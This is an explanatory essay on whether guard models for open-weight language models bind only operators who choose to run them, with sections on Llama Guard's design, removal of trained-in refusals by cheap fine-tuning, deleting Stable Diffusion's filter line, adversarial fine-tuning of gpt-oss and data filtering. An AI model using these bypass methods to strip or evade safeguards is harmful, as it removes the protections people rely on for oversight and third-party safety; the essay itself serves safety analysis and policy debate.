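# The objection that guard models are optional for whoever runs open weights

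## What a guard model is and who decides whether it runs

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of a language model as safe or unsafe. The software around the model can then block whatever the guard flags. Some developers that publish language models for anyone to download also publish guard models for them, as Meta has done since December 2023 with its Llama Guard series. Critics object that anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the guard, so the guard protects only when the person running the model chooses to use it. Defenders reply that companies release guards for developers who are building legitimate products. The dispute depends partly on where the guard sits and who switches it on.

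### Open weights and trained-in refusals

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model on their own machines. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), most open models are open-weight but not fully open-source, because their developers withhold the training code and data. This distinction hardly matters for guard models, because the weights are enough to run the model and to train it further.

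The hardware need not be exotic either. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At the other end of the scale is Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters whose weights Meta published in October 2026. Two Apple desktop computers can hold and run all of it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). (Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported.)

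Developers usually put some protection into the weights themselves. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further to decline harmful requests, and the result is a trained-in refusal. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a model trained this way learns the safety policies directly and reasons about what they allow. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry, in its words, "their own considerations".

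Anyone who copies a model's weights also copies its trained tendency to refuse, whether or not they want it. A cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, may get past that tendency, and further training may gradually remove it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that once the weights are out, determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals, and OpenAI could neither add new protections nor revoke access.

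A guard model is a second model, with its own weights, that works on the text passing into and out of the main model and leaves the main model unchanged. An operator can remove this safeguard by not running the guard, whereas defeating a refusal trained into the main model requires changing that model's weights or finding a prompt that gets around the refusal.

### One request, two checks

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the first model of that name, illustrates the checking with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.

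In a guarded system, the software checks the user's question with a guard model before passing it to the main model. It sends the guard a prompt with four parts: an instruction to assess the user's messages, a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation so far, and a description of the expected output. If the user asks how to buy a tiger, for example, the guard returns the single word "safe" because the question fits none of the listed categories, and the software passes the question on.

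The main model then writes its answer, and the software fills in a second form with both the question and the answer, because an answer can be hard to judge without the question. This time the instruction is to assess the assistant's message. The guard returns "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code for criminal planning. The software can then withhold the answer and show the user something else.

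The guard only produces that label, a word or two of text. It cannot block anything itself, so another program has to act on the label. Hugging Face, the platform where many developers share models, describes the usual arrangement in its post on Llama Guard 4. The main model never receives a user message that the guard has classed as unsafe, and the service can filter out an unsafe answer. Because the service controls this behaviour, its operator could instead record the label and let the answer through.

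Operators can also use one check without the other. Checking only the prompt catches a harmful request before the main model processes it. Checking only the answer lets the main model respond safely to a harmful request, and the system blocks the answer only if it is harmful. Meta explains this trade-off in its description of Llama Guard 4, which the chip maker NVIDIA reproduces on its model-hosting site. Meta also reports that in some internal tests, the prompt check reduced violations more than the answer check did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

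Before a guard model gives its one-word verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, as any language model does. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its output can serve as a score, and the operator's software can block everything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful material but also more harmless material, so someone running a homework helper for children might well choose a lower one than someone running a tool for security researchers.

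### How Meta built Llama Guard, and what came after

Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three sizes of Meta's language model then available, because a small guard costs less to run. They took opening prompts from a collection of conversations about harmlessness gathered by the AI company Anthropic, and had an internal Llama model write both compliant and refusing answers. Meta's in-house red team, the staff who probe its models for weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts with their responses, with three quarters used for training and the rest for testing.

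The six harm categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts, guns and illegal weapons for 166, and suicide and self-harm for 89. Slightly more than half of the prompts were safe.

The operator decides what counts as harm, as well as whether anyone checks for it. The software includes a list of categories in the form it sends to the guard each time, and Inan and colleagues wanted the guard to judge by that list alone. So they took some examples of harmful text, removed the category that the text violated from the list, and changed the correct label to "safe". A guard trained this way should pass instructions for making a weapon if the operator has removed weapons from the list. This is useful to a company whose rules differ from Meta's.

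Later versions kept this design. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that covers eight languages and follows a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and checks images together with text. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its main models. In each layer it pruned, Meta removed sixteen specialised components that share the work between them and kept the one component that handles every input. It then trained the remaining model as a classifier. The list of categories has grown to fourteen, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, elections and the abuse of tools that run code. In March 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still described Llama Guard 4 as the company's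 latest safeguard model.

Other developers have released their own guards, and the newer ones leave even more to the operator. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, has no fixed list of harms. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it and shows the reasoning. In March 2026 the company added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents them as a way for developers to turn safety requirements into working classifiers.

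The French company Mistral AI went for something smaller. Its guard Shieldstral, from August 2026, has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor. As Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains, the operator puts the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The software then takes the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, y for "yes" and n for "no", and turns them into a single value between 0 and 1:

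score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

The operator again chooses the threshold.

### A separate download

Llama Guard 4 has its own download link, weights and instructions. The Llama 4 models it accompanies run without it, because nothing in their weights calls it. The operator writes or installs the software that connects the two. Meta publishes sample code for this, and its *Llama Protections* recommends thoroughly checking all inputs to and outputs from a language model.

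Meta's wording is firm but advisory. The Llama 4 model card, as quoted in the *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a site that keeps records of technology companies' terms and policies, states that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and lists Llama Guard among the protections that developers "should deploy" with them. OpenAI states more bluntly that developers decide "how, if at all," to use the conclusions of its own guard model.

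In a hosted service such as ChatGPT, by contrast, the main model and the classifiers around it run on servers that OpenAI controls, and users have no direct access to either. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant material, then has a larger reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, check it against a detailed policy. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. OpenAI can tighten the policy for every user from one day to the next.

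OpenAI does not control how gpt-oss is run. It says on its help pages that it does not serve the weights through ChatGPT or its API, so they always run on somebody else's machine. In the model card, OpenAI warns that businesses wanting the protections of its hosted products will in some contexts have to build extra safeguards themselves.

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes a strategy of layering safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. A company that hosts its model can manage all of these layers, but one that publishes the weights controls only the training and depends on whoever runs the model for the rest.

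### Operators and users

The operator is the person or company that runs the weights and decides what software surrounds them. A user is anyone who sends requests to the model. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Llama 4, the bank is the operator and its customers are the users. A customer who wants instructions for fraud can try to trick any guard the bank has installed, but can't switch it off.

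Someone who runs Muse Spark Open on computers at home is both operator and user, and decides whether those machines have a guard. Several cloud companies, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, run Muse Spark Open on their own hardware and sell access to it. The cloud company is then the operator, and a guard it applied to all traffic would bind its customers just as OpenAI's guards bind ChatGPT users. An app maker who rents the model this way can add a second guard in the app but cannot remove the first. The app maker could also download the weights and become an operator.

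So a malicious user of a guarded service has to get past the guard model, but a malicious operator can choose not to run one.

Three kinds of operator matter for the dispute. The first is the cooperative deployer, such as the bank, who wants harmful requests and answers blocked. This operator picks a guard, writes or adapts a policy, sets thresholds and decides what happens to flagged messages. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) now offers practical guidance for this work. It compares guards by cost, speed, ease of adjustment and accuracy on the operator's own policy, and covers when a small guard should pass a doubtful case to a larger one.

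The careless operator means no harm but never installs a guard. This might be a start-up in a hurry, or a hobbyist who puts a chatbot online for friends and does not know that guards exist. The extra memory and delay can also put an operator off. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single graphics processor, but the operator may not have budgeted for another one, and OpenAI cautions that its gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. Without a guard, the service's only safeguard is the main model's training to refuse harmful requests.

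The last kind of operator intends harm. For instance, someone who wants help with a cyberattack might download a model so that no company can watch or intervene. This person doesn't have to get past a guard model, because they can choose not to install one. The refusals trained into the weights remain, but an operator has the access needed to train them away.

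## The case that a guard binds only those who choose to run it

The objection predates Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had already described how easily someone who has a model's weights can do without its filters, and it was discussing content filters in general. A developer adds such a filter after training, in the inference code, which is the program that loads the weights and runs the model. Anyone who has the weights can write inference code without the filter, and even in 2023 a chatbot could write that code for them.

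Their example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights. Users could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of the inference code.

Seger and colleagues also expected people to fine-tune open models for harmful purposes, and they pointed out that access to one model's weights can help attackers find jailbreaks that work on other models. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first.

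### The argument in steps

Applied to guard models, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A guard model is separate from the weights of the model it screens.
2. The operator, who runs those weights, decides whether to run the guard as well.
3. An operator who intends harm will decide against it.
4. So the guard does nothing to stop that operator.

The first step holds for Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which are all separate downloads. Llama Guard is easier to avoid than the Stable Diffusion filter was. Stable Diffusion's original code included the filter unless users removed it, whereas people who download Llama 4 get no guard unless they add one. This makes little difference to a hostile operator, who can delete a line of code, but a large difference to a careless one. If Llama 4 came with a filter on by default, the hobbyist with a chatbot for friends would have it without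 knowing that it existed.

The operators differ at the second step. The bank decides to run a guard, while the careless operator makes no decision either way. A developer could help the careless operator by shipping the guard switched on, but an operator who doesn't want it can still turn it off.

The second step fails for a malicious customer of the bank, who still has to get past the guard. If the guard's weights are published, the customer can practise on a copy at home. The customer can instead download an open model and become an operator. That works well for getting help with writing malware, although the bank's guard has still kept the bank's own service from providing it. But running Llama 4 at home doesn't help a customer who wants the bank's assistant to reveal somebody else's account details.

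Leaving a guarded service to run the weights oneself also takes hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Smaller models need far less computing power and expertise.

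The third step is almost true by definition if the person with bad intentions controls the software. But an employee who wants to misuse a company's guarded model is usually just another user of it, like the bank's customer.

### From "optional" to "theatre"

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, made a blunt version of the objection in its November 2024 article *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*. Reuters had reported that the Chinese military was using Llama models to develop AI tools, and Meta had replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its acceptable use policy. The article argued that Meta had no way to enforce the policy, that its advertised "safety layer" was "an optional download you have to manually install", and that the refusals trained into the models could be removed in minutes. It concluded that Meta's guardrails and policies were "simply theatre,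 designed to provide political cover rather than meaningful protection", though it granted that releasing weights is not inherently wrong and that the benefits might well outweigh the downsides.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Seger, 2026) draws a milder conclusion from the same facts. It says input and output filters could be "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models", but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. Its survey of 16 unsolved technical problems leaves filters out because it covers only safeguards that can be applied to an open release and can't be trivially disabled. It adds that measures outside its scope may still be crucial.

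Some developers of open models accept the point too. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open models. They write that open-weight developers "cannot rely on system-level safeguards", and that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is right from a developer's perspective. A bank that runs an open model behind a guard has a second mitigation, but the developer can't count on the bank to install the guard, or know whether it has.

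Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in the question, made a similar argument in July 2026. It said that open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones because "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage". A cooperative deployer can apply a guard routinely, so the difficulty lies in keeping it on when somebody else runs the model. Anthropic nevertheless opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, on the ground that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The argument against the ban resembles the argument against relying on guards, since each measure would mostly bind people who were not the problem.

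According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article from that October, Seger also said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Someone can think a guard is useless against hostile operators and still want the weights published.

All these critics agree that a guard gives no protection against an operator who doesn't want it. The four steps don't establish the stronger claim that guards are "theatre". That would follow if hardly anyone ran guards, or if guards failed where people did run them, but the argument doesn't address either of these factual questions.

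The charge of "theatre" can also be read in a way that needs less support. Transformer objected largely to how Meta talked about its safeguards, which executives cited to Congress and the press as signs of a responsible approach. If a company offers its guard as a reason why publishing the weights won't help criminals, the modest conclusion is enough to refute that claim, however well the guard works for the bank. On this reading, the company's claim is at fault, and the guard itself may be a good tool.

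### Refusals come off as well

A defender of guards can reply that if a safeguard is worthless whenever a hostile operator can remove it, then trained-in refusals are worthless too, yet hardly anyone thinks developers should stop training them.

The factual part of this reply is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards. Developers have begun to use techniques meant to resist this, and OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models did not reach its threshold for high capability. But the report notes that researchers still struggle to evaluate how robust such safeguards are, so their effectiveness against real attacks is uncertain.

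Removing a model's safety training is cheap. Transformer cited a study that put the cost at $200 for Llama 2. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a personal blog post, puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 and which is much more capable than Llama 2. In tests by Anthropic that Vonk recounts, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, succeeded in 56.

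Before the release, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Such screening and monitoring normally run on the host's servers, in which case only the training is released with the weights. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model had come out "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Part of that difference may come from guards that Anthropic runs itself, since it screens requests to its hosted models with automated systems.

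Many hostile operators won't have to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable them. Tse and colleagues describe how this changes who can do harm, since a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it for ordinary users to download and run. Something similar has already happened with image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models of the same general type as Stable Diffusion have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

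How much do the refusals hold back in the first place? Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They wanted to know how much dangerous help a model gives before and after someone removes its safeguards. A direct test would need expert answers to real weapons questions, which would be hazardous to publish, so they multiplied two safer measurements:

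effective dangerous capability = accuracy on proxy questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The proxy questions, which are harmless multiple-choice items on neighbouring subjects, measure the model's knowledge, and the dangerous requests measure how often it complies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 70% of the proxy questions right and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If retraining raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.665, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.63.

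Dombrowski and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. They needed only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers to remove the Llama models' refusals. The gap widened as the models grew, as one would expect if larger models know more and their refusals were hiding it. The score is a rough proxy, since a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still give poor guidance on a laboratory procedure. Still, the result suggests that refusals conceal more in larger models, where removing them matters most.

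The defender is right that refusals can be removed, but the more careful critics don't apply a double standard. Casper and colleagues leave both ordinary refusal training and content filters out of their survey, and keep only training methods designed to resist tampering. Transformer dismissed both safeguards in the same paragraph. The defender's point therefore extends the objection to nearly every safeguard that developers now attach to an open model, since a hostile operator can remove those as well.

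Guards and refusals still differ in practice, because an operator has to add a guard but has to remove the model's refusals. A careless operator therefore ends up with the model's refusals but no guard. For a hostile operator, removing the refusals takes at most a modest sum of money and some technical skill, and once somebody has published a copy without them, it takes only a search and a download.

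A hostile operator can leave out a guard because it is separate from the model, but that separation also protects the guard from a cooperative operator's mistakes. Tse and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A bank that trains an open model on its own customer-service records may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, but the training doesn't change the guard.

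### Leaving the knowledge out

Seger and colleagues also observed that giving a model new dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning is harder than removing a filter, because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and technical expertise. A safeguard that forced a hostile operator to do this fine-tuning would be harder to overcome than a guard or a refusal.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers can build a safeguard into a model by filtering its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full data. For the others, the researchers removed biology text that might be relevant to weapons. A keyword search flagged less than 10% of the documents. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document. A looser one used a small classifier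 to check the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

Much like a guard model, that classifier sorts text into harmful and harmless. But the developer runs it once, before the weights exist, so no later operator can choose whether to run it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this set, when blind guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a second test that doesn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test. They showed no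 apparent loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Across all the tests, the filtered models resisted tampering better than the alternatives in every case but one. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

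O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much this helps against a determined opponent. They point out that ten thousand steps is not very many, and that anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The collection they used contains 24,453 documents, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Nobody has yet worked out how the effort of assembling truly dangerous material relates to what a model would learn from it.

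There is also a way around the missing knowledge that needs no training. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences survived when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A model with a search tool could find such passages for itself. (O'Brien and colleagues note that in such cases the person could also search directly, which limits how much the model adds.)

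The method also covers less than a guard does. It seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. A guard can screen for those tendencies. The models in the experiment were also small and less capable than other open models of their size, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Tse and colleagues still rank data filtering among the most durable defences available for open weights, but Casper and colleagues report mixed results, including a study of gpt-oss in which one form of filtering didn't work. They also list as unsolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, the ability that worried Fasano and colleagues in GLM-5.3, without damaging defensive security work, which draws on much the same knowledge.

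## The case that guard models are meant for legitimate deployments

Meta's guidance presents guard models as a way for developers to enforce their own policies, which is a narrower job than stopping whoever downloads the weights. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), which accompanied Llama 3.1, describes the model as one part of a larger system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". The developer decides what the product is for, writes a policy on what it may say, and adds filters to enforce that policy. The Llama 4 model card's warning against deploying the model in isolation follows from the same idea. Meta's *Developer Use Guide* presents the updated Llama Guard that came with Llama 4 as part of a "system-level approach".

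### Rules that depend on the product

Whether a text is harmful often depends on where it appears. Meta's 2024 guide notes that a word can be sexually suggestive in one setting and ordinary in a medical one, so a list of banned words would hamper a medical service. A tutor for children needs stricter rules about the same words. Meta also imagines a product with a policy against helping scammers, whose user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. Refusing would be more cautious but less helpful than explaining, and a bank that teaches its customers to recognise fraud would presumably want the explanation. If Meta trained a single answer to such questions into the weights, it would be wrong for some products.

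A separate guard lets each developer set content limits for their own product and change them later. The developer can edit the list of harm categories that the software sends to Llama Guard, or tune the guard on examples from the product. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* links to ready-made notebooks for tuning. Neither method changes the main model, so a company can revise its policy on gambling, for example, without retraining a model with 405 billion parameters.

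Meta expects misuse to come from the user rather than the operator. In its guide, it reminds developers that they don't control what users type and that safeguards trained into a model may fail. It also warns that an outside tool connected to the model can introduce harmful text, and recommends using Llama Guard to check that text before it reaches a user. An operator in this position wants the guard to run, so the guard is useful even though the operator can switch it off.

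On this view, Transformer's complaint that Llama Guard is an optional download is accurate but misses the tool's purpose. The reply works well for rules that vary between products, but less well for harms that no legitimate product needs to risk. Neither the medical service nor the tutor needs instructions for spreading a nerve agent, and most victims of an attack would be people who use neither. Meta needs a different argument for publishing weights despite such harms, and its security tests of Llama 3 provided one.

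### Whose risk a guard reduces

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, tested Meta's Llama 3 models for eight cybersecurity risks. They classed four as risks to third parties: phishing, helping people hack, hacking autonomously, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. They classed the other four as risks to application developers and their users: prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack the model), suggesting insecure code, running malicious code, and agreeing to help with cyberattacks.

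Wan and colleagues tested the models for application risks with and without guards, but they judged the overall risk with guards in place because they expected developers to add them "as a matter of best practice". That judgement doesn't cover a careless operator who runs the model without guards. For the third-party risks, they tried to find out how much the models could help an attacker.

In the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' abilities. Each model tried to persuade another language model, playing the victim, to do something like open a malicious attachment. A judge model scored 250 test cases per model, and four people scored a sample of ten. On the scale the human scorers used, where 2 meant poor persuasion and 3 meant intermediate, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and the open model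 Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The researchers concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than existing alternatives.

They also had 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, work on hacking challenges for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with both a search engine and an unmoderated Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more stages and experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect. In 85 runs where Llama 3 models attacked a simulated network on their own, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

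Llama 3 405B did better than every other model in the test on software flaws, so comparison with rivals was less reassuring there. Wan and colleagues relied instead on the model's absolute limits. The test programs were toy-sized, and the researchers saw no evidence that any AI system yet outperformed conventional methods on real software.

None of these findings depends on a guard. When Wan and colleagues recommend Llama Guard 3 against attackers, they are addressing cloud companies that host the model, which they elsewhere call "benign cloud hosting services". In effect, they concede that a guard doesn't restrain a hostile operator. They argue that the third-party risk is tolerable because the model was too weak, or too similar to what attackers could already get, to make much difference.

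That answers the question of whether publishing Llama 3 was reckless, but the answer goes out of date as models improve. In 2024, all of Llama 3's exploitation attempts failed. Two years later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was building complete browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. A developer releasing a model like that can't rely on its weakness and has to compare it with other models instead.

The way Wan and colleagues classify risks also understates how much a guard can protect outsiders. They class a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks as an application risk because it "could lead to abuse of models hosted by benign providers", but someone who gets an attack plan from a chatbot will use it against a third party. The hacking experiments measured how much a model's help would benefit an attacker, whereas this test measured whether a hosted model would give that help. The victim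 is the same in both cases, and only who runs the model differs. A guard on a hosted service can therefore protect outsiders from that service's users, and in Meta's tests Llama Guard 3 roughly halved the rate at which models helped with attacks. The objection is right that operators can leave the guard off, but it doesn't show that guards do nothing about third-party risk.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

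OpenAI called its safety document for gpt-oss a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems around the models. It left them to decide how to keep those systems safe. But OpenAI had to decide for itself whether to release the models, and for that decision it assumed an operator who wanted to do harm.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the attacker OpenAI had in mind. This attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then played the attacker's part with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models:

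- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model during further training for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
- **Biology.** They trained it to use a web browser while working on biology problems. These included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had deliberately put mistakes for it to find.
- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

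The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, the model beat o3 by one point on one measure and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high capability. The model generally outscored the other open models compared, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but on most tests another open model already came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model never succeeded without hints in simulated networks that required a chain of steps.

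Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available to attackers without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. The reasoning did not involve guard models. OpenAI released its open guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, nearly three months after the gpt-oss models.

The comparison has errors in both directions. The other open models got no malicious training, so the test probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them. But the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and a real attacker might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues also warn that comparing each release only with earlier models can miss risk that builds up over time, so they say developers should consider the absolute risk as well. If each new open model scored two points higher on a test of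 dangerous skills than the best one before it, for example, every release would look harmless by comparison, but attackers would have gained twenty points after ten releases.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "high" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them. The reassuring finding that gpt-oss stayed below "high" capability therefore depends on thresholds that outsiders can't see.

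OpenAI asked METR only for improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR took no view on whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the review before publication. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. It also noted that a biology start-up with more resources, a case outside the threat model, might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and publish the result.

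### Meta closes its models and opens them again

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a proprietary model in April 2026, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the Muse family would include open models. Two days before the launch, Axios's *Scoop* had cited unnamed sources as saying that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that open versions wouldn't add new levels of safety risk. The views it attributed to Alexandr Wang, who oversaw the models, were mostly about wide access and an American alternative for developers, though Wang had also indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

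Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that, before applying safeguards, Meta assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely to reach its "high risk" category. Meta then added several layers of protection and released Muse Spark as the model behind its own assistant, Meta AI. Because Meta runs that service, it can keep any protection outside the weights switched on, which it couldn't do for a copy on someone else's computer.

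Muse Glimmer, the first open model in the family, came out in August. It has 30 billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card, and is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version, repeats the advice from the Llama years almost word for word. Meta "strongly" recommends deploying Glimmer within a larger system with additional guardrails, and "not as an endpoint in itself". The release includes the full and compressed weights, a component for reading images, and a small helper model that speeds up text generation, but no guard model. The card's commands for starting Glimmer on a home computer don't load one either.

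Meta did test common uses, such as chatbots, with filters on the prompts and answers, but didn't name those filters in the card. A developer could add Llama Guard, since the menu on Meta's *Muse Spark* page still listed the Llama Protections collection under "Safety". For agents that act on a user's behalf, Meta suggests a different guardrail, which is to have a person confirm anything irreversible. Meta is again leaving developers to choose the safeguards, but with fewer tools. Whoever deploys Glimmer where people under 18 might use it is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

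Meta justified releasing Glimmer itself on other grounds. It found that Glimmer was roughly as capable in chemistry and biology as open models of similar size, and less capable than the larger open model Kimi K3, so it judged Glimmer unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred that the cyber risk was moderate or lower because Glimmer is broadly weaker than the original Muse Spark. Wan and colleagues applied much the same reasoning to Llama 3 in 2024, and it has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues identified.

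Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026), written by Meta's PyTorch team, explains that Meta gave this version extra safety training so that it would better resist misuse when somebody runs it alone, "without system guardrails". Meta is openly planning for operators who run no guard, and it strengthened the weights for that reason, which is close to what the critics had asked for.

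It is harder to tell how much the extra training achieves against a hostile operator. Meta reported strong safeguards across the risks it measured, and said that the model met its thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report would follow. It didn't say in the announcement whether it had first tried to train the safeguards away, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. On the same day, it gave developers software for training the model further. Legitimate developers need it to adapt the model to their products, but an attacker can also use it to remove refusals.

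### When a refusal stops the defender

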